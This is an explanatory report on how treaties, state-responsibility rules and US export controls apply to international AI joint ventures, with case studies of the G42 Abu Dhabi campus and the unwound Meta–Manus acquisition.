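# International joint ventures in AI development and how treaties can reach them

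## Joint ventures in AI and whom a treaty binds

In a joint venture, two or more independent partners share the cost, control and results. They may set up a jointly owned company or only sign a contract. In artificial intelligence, the partners often come from different countries and include governments, private companies, universities, investment funds and state-owned companies. A treaty is an agreement between states and binds those that have joined it, so it can reach a joint venture only through member states that have some legal authority over the partners or their equipment.

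*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) lists the Council of Europe's framework convention, open for signature since September 2024, as the only binding international treaty on AI, and finds that none of its duties are directed at general-purpose models. Researchers have proposed much more. One reason they give for preferring international agreements to national laws is that the supply chain for AI hardware is already global. Most of the proposals reviewed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would regulate any model trained with more than a set amount of compute (processing power). A few proposals would have states build the most powerful models together. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, for instance, propose a "Multinational AGI Consortium" to develop all models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point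 operations, the number of calculations used in training). A treaty might therefore have to restrain a joint venture, or it might create one.

### The partners and what they pool

Three pairings of partners raise different legal problems. The simplest is between states that run a project together and have all joined the relevant treaty. Each state owes the others the same duties and can complain if a partner breaks them.

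A state that has agreed to be bound by a treaty (a party) may also work with a state that has not (a non-party). The two may then share a data centre even though only one of them has promised never to train a certain kind of model.

A state may also work with a non-state actor, meaning any company, university, fund or person. Governments provide land, electricity, money and permits, and companies do most of the engineering. These pairings overlap at the AI campus in Abu Dhabi, for example, where a state-backed company works with American firms. A lawyer therefore has to ask both what each government has promised and to whom the company's conduct is attributed.

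Partners in an AI venture combine money, chips, staff, data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model; anyone with a copy can run it). These can all be in different places. For example, a fund in one country could pay for specialised chips in a data centre in a second. Engineers in a third country could run the training on text and images stored in a fourth, and the finished weights could go to a customer in a fifth. This arrangement is not technically unusual. The engineers use the chips over a network, so no goods cross a border while they work.

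The inputs also differ in how easily a government can track them. Scholefield and colleagues quote a description of compute as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable", because it is a physical resource with a concentrated supply chain. A data center draws a lot of power and stays in one place. Model weights are a file, and a rule about the data center can't recover a copy that has left the country.

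### Why a treaty stops at its members

The basic rules on treaties are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980. It defines a treaty, for its own purposes, as a written agreement between states under international law. A contract between a government's investment fund and a chip company, however large, is therefore not a treaty in this sense.

Under Article 26 a treaty binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith. Under Article 34 a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a "third State", the convention's term for a non-party, unless that state consents. A non-party takes on a duty only if the parties meant the treaty to create one and the non-party expressly accepts it in writing (Article 35). If the parties mean to give a non-party a right, the law presumes that it consents unless there is some sign to the contrary (Article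 36). The members of an AI treaty could therefore offer non-parties access to safety research fairly easily, but they could not impose inspections on them by a vote among themselves.

Article 38 leaves open one indirect way for a treaty rule to bind non-parties, which is by becoming custom. Custom is law that grows out of what states generally do because they believe they are obliged to. The only binding AI treaty contains no duty directed at general-purpose models, so it is hard to see how a customary limit on training them could exist yet.

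A state can also make conflicting treaty commitments. Suppose it has agreed by treaty to supply a neighbour with a data centre, and later joins an AI treaty that forbids the supply and that the neighbour has not joined. Under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, where two treaties deal with the same subject matter, the treaty that both states have joined governs relations between them. The neighbour can therefore still demand its data centre, while the other members of the AI treaty can demand that it not be built. The article expressly leaves open the state's responsibility for having made incompatible promises. A government with existing ventures abroad would want to resolve such conflicts before joining an AI treaty.

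A treaty normally reaches companies only through implementing law, the national law by which a party imposes the treaty's duties on companies and people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the duties in the Council of Europe convention as principles that members put into effect in domestic law, and says that members have a choice about the private sector. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing dual-use technologies* that even UN Security Council sanctions, a much stronger measure, require each member state to carry them out at the national level and report back.

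If a treaty requires a party to pass an implementing law and it never does, the party is in breach, and Article 27 of the United Nations convention bars it from using its own internal law as an excuse. But a company in that state that trains a model the treaty forbids has generally broken no law. The other members can raise the matter with the government, but they may get no further.

### How a state gets hold of a venture

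An implementing law works only if the state has jurisdiction, the legal power to make and enforce rules over a place, person, company or thing. Three grounds for jurisdiction matter most here.

Territory is the firmest basis for reaching a joint venture. Under Article 29 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty ordinarily binds a party in respect of its entire territory. A state can also send inspectors into a data centre on its own soil whoever owns the machines, even if every partner in the venture is foreign.

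A state can regulate its own citizens and companies abroad on the basis of their nationality. This power is weaker over joint ventures, because a company generally has the nationality of the country where it is registered, and the partners choose that country. If an American firm and a Gulf fund register their venture in the Gulf, the venture is a foreign company, though the United States can still regulate the American parent and any American engineers who work for the venture.

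The third ground is control of exported goods and technology. An export control is a national rule that requires permission before listed goods, software or knowledge go abroad or to foreigners. It can reach a non-party in practice, because the exporting state attaches conditions to the licence and the buyer accepts them to get the chips. Some states, including the United States, also claim authority over later re-export. But a rule written for shipments does not cover remote access, and a buyer with another supplier can ignore the conditions. States try to coordinate their lists, as in the Wassenaar Arrangement on arms and dual-use goods. Its members decide by consensus, and Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has blocked updates to its control lists.

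A treaty can use several grounds at once. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* requires members without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear activities. This duty covers work within a state's territory, under its jurisdiction, or "carried out under its control anywhere". The treaty also forbids every party to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to any state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under the same inspections. A non-party that wants to buy fuel from a member therefore has to let inspectors in. An AI treaty could apply the same condition to chips, but whether it would work depends on how many of the suppliers are members.

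### When a company's conduct counts as the state's

If a state joins a treaty limiting the size of training runs and a company it owns exceeds the limit, has the state breached the treaty?

The answer depends on attribution, which means treating the conduct of a person or company as the conduct of a state. The standard statement of the rules is *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty; the UN General Assembly "took note" of them that December, according to an editors' note to a reprint of the report by the International Law Commission (2001). The Commission described its work as partly codification of existing law and partly its progressive development, so not every provision has the same standing. Under Article 2, a state commits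 an internationally wrongful act only when conduct is both attributable to it and a breach of one of its obligations.

Article 4 covers organs of the state, such as ministries, courts, armies and provincial governments. Anything they do in that capacity is an act of the state, even if it is commercial. If a ministry of technology signs the venture contract and runs the training itself, its conduct is clearly the state's. If a body in fact works as a state organ, the government cannot avoid responsibility by classifying it as something else under its own law.

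Most state-owned AI companies will not be organs of the state. Bekker (2023), in *State responsibility for acts of SOEs*, quotes the definition used by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, under which a state-owned enterprise is an entity separate from public administration that has a commercial activity and in which the government has a controlling interest. Even a significant minority stake can be enough. Article 5 covers entities that are not state organs. It attributes a company's conduct to the state if the law empowers the company to exercise governmental authority and the company is using that authority at the time. The state's share of the capital is not decisive. The Commission's example is a railway company with police powers, whose policing is an act of the state but whose ticket sales are not. By the same reasoning, a state-owned AI company with legal authority to decide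 which other firms may use the national data centres acts for the state when it refuses one of them, but not when it trains a model to sell.

That leaves Article 8, which covers conduct on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the specific conduct at issue. The Commission treats a state-owned company as legally separate from its owner unless the company is a mere device or a vehicle for fraud or evasion. It cites claims against Iran after the revolution. In a case against the National Iranian Oil Company, the tribunal did not attribute the company's seizure of property to Iran because nothing proved that the state had used its ownership to direct the seizure. In other cases, there was evidence that the state had used its stake to bring about a particular result, and the conduct counted as the state's.

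General support is not enough either. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had financed and supported the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but that this did not make it responsible for everything they did. Responsibility would have required "effective control" of the operations concerned. An international criminal tribunal later used a looser test of "overall control" in the Tadić case, though the Commission pointed out that the tribunal was dealing with a different legal question. These cases concern rebels and expropriation, and nobody can be sure how a court would apply them to a training run. Still, they suggest that a government does not make a company's training run its own just by paying for the chips and appointing the board, though a minister's written order to start the run could have that effect.

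Some lawyers worry that countries could be using state-owned enterprises to get round their obligations, a question the US-Asia Law Institute raised in an outline of a talk (USALI, 2021). This is hard to prove, because an owner can make its wishes known without leaving a document. Treaty drafters can avoid this problem by giving each party a duty to prevent the conduct, whoever carries it out. International courts already apply duties of this type. In the Corfu Channel case, Albania was responsible for failing to warn British ships of mines in its waters, though a different state had apparently laid them. Under such a clause, the owner of the AI company would be responsible for failing to stop the run, and nobody would have to show who ordered it.

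Two states can also run an AI project through a joint organ, whose conduct is then attributable to both. Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom once administered the island of Nauru together. When Nauru brought a claim over phosphate lands against Australia alone, the International Court of Justice rejected the objection that the other two had to be parties to the case. Australia then settled, agreeing to pay the full amount of the claim, and the other two governments later agreed to contribute. But a state is responsible only if the conduct also breaches an obligation that binds it. If only one owner of a joint AI laboratory has joined a treaty, a training run that violates the treaty is attributable to both states but is a breach only by the one that joined.

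### Helping somebody else do it

A partner in a joint venture may take no part in the forbidden activity beyond lending a building. The general rule, in Article 16 of the 2001 articles on state responsibility, is that a state that aids or assists another state in an internationally wrongful act is itself responsible, on certain conditions. The International Law Commission gives as examples knowingly providing an essential facility and financing the activity, which fairly describes what many partners in AI ventures do.

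The conditions are easiest to follow in order:

1. There must be a wrongful act by the assisted state. Help with something lawful is lawful under this article.
2. The helper must know the circumstances that make the act wrongful. A state that gives money or equipment does not normally take on the risk that the recipient will misuse it.
3. The help must be given with a view to facilitating the act and must contribute significantly to it, though it need not be indispensable. This element of intention comes from the Commission's commentary; the article itself mentions only knowledge.
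4. The act must be one that would also have been wrongful if the helper had committed it. In a treaty case, the helper has to owe the same duty.

The Commission's reason for the last condition is that a state "cannot do by another what it cannot do by itself", but remains free to act against obligations that only other states have undertaken. Without this condition, Article 16 would indirectly bind states to treaties they had not joined, contrary to Article 34 of the Vienna Convention.

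The article does not apply when a party to the treaty and a non-party form a venture and one helps the other carry out a training run that the treaty forbids. If the party ships chips to the non-party for the run, the first condition fails, because the non-party never promised to refrain and so commits no wrong. If the non-party instead hosts the run for the party, the party commits a wrong, but the fourth condition fails because the host does not owe the duty.

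| Who helps | Who receives the help | Article 16, where the only rule at stake is the AI treaty's limit on training |
|---|---|---|
| Party | Party | Applies, if the helper had the knowledge and the intention |
| Party | Non-party | Does not apply: the non-party breaks no duty |
| Non-party | Party | Does not apply: the helper does not owe the duty |
| Party | Company | Does not apply on its wording, unless the company's conduct counts as that of a state bound by the treaty |

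The last row follows from the words "another State" in Article 16. Just Security, a legal forum, has discussed whether the rule also applies when states aid organised armed groups, a question that troubles governments with local partner forces. A company training a model is even further than an armed group from the situation the Commission had in mind.

Past disputes over Article 16 are mostly military. Chatham House (2016), the London policy institute, lists the states that opened their airspace or territory to the forces invading Iraq in 2003, and allegations that other states had assisted American drone strikes. An older dispute shows why the first condition matters. In 1986 American aircraft flew from British bases to bomb Tripoli, and Libya held Britain partly responsible. The British government admitted that the bases were used but said the raid was lawful self-defence. If it was, Britain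 had not assisted a wrongful act. The nearest parallel to a shared data centre is an allegation from 1998 that Sudan had let Iraqi technicians use its installations for some steps in making nerve gas. Iraq's representative at the UN denied it.

Even a good claim against a state for helping another state break the law may never be heard. The International Court of Justice will not rule on a state's responsibility if it would first have to decide whether an absent state that has not consented to its jurisdiction broke the law. To hold the helping state responsible, the Court must first make that decision about the state that received the help.

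### The assistance clause

Treaty drafters can avoid all of this with an assistance clause, which forbids parties to help anyone else do what the treaty prohibits and so makes help a breach in its own right. The classic wording is in Article I of the NPT, where each party with nuclear weapons undertakes not to "assist, encourage, or induce" any non-nuclear-weapon state to make or acquire them. "Any" includes states outside the treaty, since the drafters wrote "State Party to the Treaty" where they meant members only. A party that helps therefore breaks its own promise, whether or not the recipient has joined the treaty or is breaking a promise too. Article I also contains neither of the mental elements of Article 16, and the words "in any way" before "assist" leave little room to argue that the contribution was too small to count.

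The clause binds only the parties with nuclear weapons, which the treaty defines as states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The other members promise in Article II not to make such weapons or receive help with them, but the treaty has no matching ban on their helping a third country. As suppliers, they are bound by the inspection condition on material and equipment, which does not mention know-how. Much of what partners in AI share is know-how, so an AI treaty that copied this scheme would leave a large gap.

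Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bans the transfer of finished weapons to "any recipient whatsoever", which includes companies and armed groups, but its ban on assistance covers only help given to states. An AI treaty that copied the wording on assistance would not forbid a party from helping a private laboratory. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites Article I as a precedent for the assistance clause in its draft treaty.

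An assistance clause binds only states. When a chip company in a member state rents machines to a laboratory in a non-party state, its government breaks the clause if the company's conduct is attributable to the state, or if the treaty also obliges the government to stop its companies from helping. To stop them, the government needs an implementing law that covers renting as well as selling.

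## The Abu Dhabi AI campus: a state-backed company and American firms

A company controlled by the United Arab Emirates (UAE) is building an AI campus in Abu Dhabi where American firms will run much of the computing. No treaty on AI limits what anyone may train there. But the United States has strong influence over the project, mostly through export controls on chips, and it has changed the terms several times since 2024.

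### From one investment to five gigawatts

The state-backed company is G42, the UAE's leading AI firm. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the country's national security adviser. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined the board. American officials had worried about G42's dealings with Chinese suppliers, and the company had begun to replace its Chinese equipment before the deal.

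The investment came with an "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement" between Microsoft and G42, who worked out the terms in consultation with both governments. Both companies committed to follow American and international rules on trade, security and responsible AI. Despite its name, the agreement was a contract between companies, so it gave neither state a treaty claim against the other.

The governments made their own arrangement a year later. On 15 May 2025 the presidents of the UAE and the United States attended the unveiling of an AI data-centre campus that will be able to draw five gigawatts of electricity. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the campus will cover ten square miles and use nuclear, solar and gas power. G42 will build and operate it with several American companies. The UAE promised to prevent diversion,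 the transfer of chips or technology to people not allowed to have them. Both governments promised to strengthen checks on customers, and they reserved the computing power for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft.

A week later G42 announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster inside the campus, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, SoftBank and Cisco. G42 was to build the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle were to operate it. At full size the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

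Chip supplies lagged behind the announcements. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. The buildings took until the end of 2026. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that Khazna, G42's data-centre company, has finished two buildings for the first 200 megawatts, which is a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4% of the planned campus. On 9 December, MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026) reported that Khazna was only beginning to commission the site, the stage at which engineers test the power and cooling. The other 100 megawatts in that headline are in Ajman, a different emirate. G42 had expected the campus's first 200 megawatts to operate in 2026.

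The Capitol Forum's *Commerce Department's National Security Watchdog Grants UAE Firm* (2026) describes G42 as controlled by the UAE, and its minority investors include Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake. Microsoft is also one of the cloud companies for which the governments reserved the campus. OpenAI is due to operate Stargate UAE and use its output, and in November 2026 it signed further agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services. According to Lee's *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (2026), funds in the region were reportedly discussing taking part in a financing round of $20–30 billion.

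### The rule of July 2026

Until July 2026 G42 needed American permission for its AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control agency, then changed the terms in a Federal Register rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The law firm Squire Patton Boggs explains in *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) that the rule widens the exceptions but leaves the licensing requirements in place, although some press coverage described it as licence-free trade with the UAE. Anyone sending advanced AI chips to the UAE still needs a licence unless the recipient is on a list.

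| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence? | Other sensitive goods under the broad "Strategic Trade Authorization" exception? |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | Yes, until 6 April 2027 | No |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment fund | No, but the Bureau "intends to favorably review" applications | No |
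| Other companies, including state-owned ones | No, but they may ask to join the list | No, but they may ask to join the list |

The rule approves Emirati government agencies but expressly excludes state-owned corporations, contractors and grantees from that approval. G42 is listed separately under its own name. Khazna is not listed, and the rule extends approval to subsidiaries in general only for the American firms, so Khazna may need a listed company to be the recipient of the chips that go into its buildings.

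An unusual condition on ownership requires G42 and Core42 to apply for approval again if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. The rule does not define a U.S. company. The term could mean a company with a majority of American shareholders, a headquarters in the United States or registration there, and these would have very different effects on who controls G42. A note to the list also makes the authorisation expire on that date unless the Bureau gives notice otherwise. Read literally, this means that G42 would need a notice from the Bureau to keep its authorisation even if it had become a U.S. company.

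G42 seems to have taken the deadline seriously. In July the Wall Street Journal reported that the company was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). By September it was reportedly in preliminary discussions about bringing in an American majority shareholder or creating a new entity in the United States. Eastmoney's *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (2026), which describes these discussions, says no final decision had been made.

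The exemption applies only if the final recipient and "all end users" of the chips are approved, so G42 cannot use it to buy chips without a licence and then pass them to an unapproved recipient. It is much less clear that a company renting time on those chips counts as an end user, since it never receives the hardware.

The published rule does not limit the number of chips, set a security standard for the buildings or the model weights, or require inspections of the campus. The Bureau instead cites the UAE's own export controls, which it praises, and the American export control officer it keeps in the country. Companies that want to join the list must ask the Bureau for an opinion, and the Secretary of Commerce has 30 days to decide after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. Even after approval, part 744 of the export regulations still applies,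 and it requires licences for certain dangerous uses and users. The Bureau added its new remote-access control to that part four months later.

### How Washington reaches a site in Abu Dhabi

American officials can inspect a data centre in Abu Dhabi only if the UAE agrees, so the United States exerts influence through the chips, the companies and the prospect that the UAE could lose future supply.

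Besides re-export, American export law covers the transfer of a chip within a single foreign country, which it calls "transfer (in-country)". An Emirati company in Abu Dhabi can therefore need Washington's permission to sell Nvidia servers to another Emirati company there. The rules can also cover chips that never passed through the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, American controls apply to certain goods made abroad with American technology. This matters because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips.

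The United States can also impose conditions on the buyer, as it did in its November 2025 authorisation. It has ordinary jurisdiction over OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft wherever they work, because they are American companies. If Washington ordered them to leave the campus, G42 would lose the operators of its main cluster and its best customers.

The pressure over G42's ownership is meant to make American leverage permanent. If G42 became an American company, the United States could regulate it by nationality instead of relying on each sale of chips. The United States favours its own companies elsewhere too. In November 2026 the Bureau began to require licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but it exempted companies with American headquarters. According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the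 exemption depends on monthly reports.

American ownership would solve less than it seems to, because the buildings, the electricity supply and most of the staff would remain in the UAE, whose government could still give orders to people on its territory. It would also make the company's conduct harder to attribute to the UAE under any future AI treaty, because the UAE could more plausibly deny directing a company that was majority-owned by Americans.

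### Renting the chips instead of buying them

Renting out access to chips is harder to police than shipping them. An inspector can count servers to check whether any have been moved, but a remote customer can use the chips with only an account and a network connection, without moving them from the licensed site.

The operator may not know who the actual customer is. A Chinese company could rent through a subsidiary in a third country, or through a reseller that buys capacity in bulk. The operator can check names, payments and ownership records, but a customer may encrypt its data, and training a chatbot looks similar to training a military model. Customers also change more often than buildings do, so a check made in January may be out of date by March.

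For years American law hardly tried to control remote access to chips. In January 2009 the Bureau issued an opinion that the export rules did not cover sales of computing capacity through the cloud, and it reaffirmed that position in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in a third country could therefore rent chips to a Chinese company that could not have bought them. Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, became the best-known suspected case. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports suspicions that it sold Chinese firms remote access to American chips.

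The Bureau of Industry and Security closed part of the gap in steps. In January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) required sellers to screen customers for unauthorised remote access as a condition of licences for some chip sales to China itself. The larger change, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. It covers data centres anywhere in the world that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will provide such companies with that computing power. If the centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator must get a licence.

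"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, has a TPP of roughly 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. They would need on the order of one megawatt of the 200 megawatts in the campus's first two buildings.

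This threshold is low for a large cloud company, but it still leaves room for serious work:

- At 16-bit precision, 12 million TPP is 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷.
- If a training run achieves 40% of that speed, which is a reasonable assumption, it performs 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.
- It would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 3.3 million seconds, or 39 days.

Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would let only an international consortium train models above that size. A Chinese customer could exceed it in under six weeks at a foreign data centre without triggering the American licence requirement. The Bureau's threshold is meant to deny rivals large amounts of computing power and is not a limit on training.

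The rule deals with some obvious evasions. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it counts data centres that share work over a network as one, and it covers American chips inside foreign-made equipment. But a customer might still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected operators, which would make one large training run difficult but would be enough for many smaller experiments or for running finished models. The supplier's duty also depends on its "knowledge", and a good front company can keep it from knowing. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt, so an operator may have to judge whether a customer is telling the truth about its software.

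It is fairly clear that G42 can receive chips without a licence under the July rule but cannot use that approval to supply a Chinese company above the threshold. The remote-access rule is in part 744, which that approval does not override.

Some gaps remain outside the UAE. Rogelberg (2026) reported on 9 December, in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*, that Chinese companies can still use Nvidia chips in data centres in the United States. The Commerce Department allowed this under both the Biden and Trump administrations. The November rule also removed an export classification for model weights that the Biden administration had introduced but nobody had enforced. In June 2026, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced a Cloud Security Act in Congress. The bill would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspicious use to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill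 Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026).

The November rule is in force, but its details could change because the Bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already served the restricted customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if they want to keep serving them. Morrison Foerster call some of the Bureau's assertions about the legality of earlier remote-access deals contestable.

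### What the critics fear

Critics of the Abu Dhabi project object that the United States is giving its best chips to G42, a company they do not trust. The Capitol Forum refers to an alleged history of technology transfers from G42 to China, and reports that the head of the Bureau has called its enforcement understaffed. If that is right, licence-free access removes a check while the Bureau has few people to look for violations afterwards.

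Servers could be physically diverted from Abu Dhabi to China, but the theft of thousands of them from a large, closely watched campus would be hard to hide. Renting is the more plausible route. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reported in July, before the November rule existed, that critics feared the computing power could be rented to Beijing. G42's business plans also make customer screening important. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, has presented AI services as a possible Emirati export, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*, and exporting them would require many foreign customers.

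Another worry is that the same Emirati leadership has an interest in both the company building the campus and firms that Washington treats as trusted because they are American. G42 and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, founded MGX in 2024, and Sheikh Tahnoon chairs it. MGX has invested in OpenAI and xAI, two of the American companies on the July list. In 2025 it also used a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company tied to President Trump's family, for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Critics saw a conflict of interest with decisions on chips for the UAE, but the White House denied there was one.

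Both governments answer that the safeguards are adequate and that the partnership serves American interests. The Bureau calls the UAE a regional leader in strategic trade controls and cites its officer's work with the Emirati authorities. It gave the UAE's military cooperation against Iran as one reason for the July rule. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips*, also linked the change to Washington's Iran strategy and to revenue for American technology firms. Microsoft and G42 can point to their assurance agreement and to the replacement of Chinese equipment before the American investment.

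The American government has since accepted much of the critics' argument about remote access. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau said its November rule was meant to prevent circumvention through data centres in third countries. Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that China had been exploiting such loopholes for years. None of this proves that G42 would break the rules. The campus is still testing its cooling and has no record of customers to examine, and the fears about G42 rest on its past and on what happened elsewhere.

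### What one government can undo

The Bureau can withdraw G42's privileges by itself. It put the July rule into effect without public notice or comment, relying on an exemption in the export control statute, and could remove a company from the list the same way. In G42's case it can also wait for 6 April 2027. Under the Bureau's November rule, any country that tolerates evasion also risks import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export control system.

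American policy has already reversed more than once. The Biden administration published a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the scheme, and it formally did so in November 2026. Any partner that had planned a data centre around the old rule had to plan again. Although a reversal can stop new shipments, it cannot return chips already installed in Abu Dhabi to the United States.

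The UAE has some freedom as well. G42 could fill a hall with processors from a supplier outside American control.

A treaty could have fixed these points for both sides. The UAE could have promised to screen every large customer, whoever made the chips, and to admit inspectors. The United States could have promised to supply chips for as long as the UAE complied. Treaties can end too. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, lets a member withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. But neither government could lawfully have changed the conditions alone, and the UAE would still have had a duty to control what happened on its territory if a company's shareholders changed.

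## Manus and Meta: a sale that China ordered undone

Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with many steps, such as market research or writing software, largely on its own. Its founders are Chinese, and an American fund helped pay for its growth. It was headquartered in Singapore when Meta, the American owner of Facebook, bought it in December 2025. In April 2026 China ordered the parties to undo the purchase, and by September they had done so. The deal was a takeover, but the Chinese and American rules that conflicted over it also apply to joint ventures.

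### Ten months from launch to sale

An analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer for the legal directory Chambers gives the fullest chronology. Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, whose engineers developed the early version of Manus, dates from April 2022, and a Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., dates from about 2023. Manus opened to invited users in March 2025. Within two months it had raised $75 million in a funding round led by the American venture capital firm Benchmark, and a Benchmark partner had joined the board.

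In mid-2025 the company moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore and closed its operations in China. According to GDN Online, re-incorporating in Singapore let the parent company bypass both American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI firms and Chinese rules on moving intellectual property and capital abroad. By December Manus had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco.

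Meta's purchase followed on 29 December. The companies never published a price, but Fortune (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report of more than $2 billion. According to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026), Meta said that no Chinese owners would remain and that Manus would stop operating in China.

Ten days later China's commerce ministry announced that it would assess the deal. China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026) lists export controls, technology trade and outbound investment among the rules the ministry meant to check. In March the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had interviewed two Manus executives and advised them not to leave China. The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* describes the two co-founders as barred from leaving, but the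 Journal described the advice as guidance, according to Chambers. The commerce ministry said it was not aware of the matter. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to withdraw from it.

### Taking the companies apart

Meta had already begun to merge Manus into its business. From the start of June, it shut Manus staff out of its internal data systems and stopped Meta employees from using Manus for internal projects, according to Stan (2026), in *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*. Manus's founders were then trying to raise $1 billion to buy the company back. A week later, The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported a $2 billion plan involving the Chinese technology company Tencent and two other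 early investors, HSG and ZhenFund. Manus was also considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026) reported in August that Tencent and other original shareholders had bought Manus back.

The data took longer to separate. Manus announced in *A Note to Our Users* (2026) that it would delete everything certain users had generated since the day Meta bought it. Those users could save their data beforehand and restore it two days later. The company cited regulatory requirements "in specific jurisdictions" without naming the jurisdictions, and said it stored its data in the United States and Singapore. On 1 September it announced that it was independent again, with its founders still in charge. Yu (2026) reported in *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset* that the company had $500 million in new funding by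 October.

Manus and Meta had worked together for five months before the data firewall went up. Meta could return the shares to their old owners and delete files, but its engineers would still know what they had learned about how the agent worked.

### How China claimed a Singapore company

The order gives no reasons. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) attributes it to the office that runs China's security reviews of foreign investment. Lawyers therefore infer that the order was made under the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, in force since January 2021. It was the first order under these Measures to require the reversal of a completed deal, according to O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026).

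The Measures cover foreign investment in China, and on paper an American company had bought a Singaporean one. Chambers reconstructs how the office could have bridged the gap:

1. Chinese law defines foreign investment as activity within China that a foreign investor conducts "directly or indirectly".
2. Manus began in China. Engineers in Beijing developed it, and in early 2025 its founder Xiao Hong still held 28% of the Beijing company.
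3. The product, technology and team stayed almost the same when the business moved, so the office could treat Meta's purchase as an indirect investment in a Chinese project.
4. The Measures apply when a foreign investor gains actual control of a business in fields such as "key technologies".
5. If the office finds a threat to national security after the investment has taken place, it can order the investor to dispose of the shares or assets and restore the earlier position.

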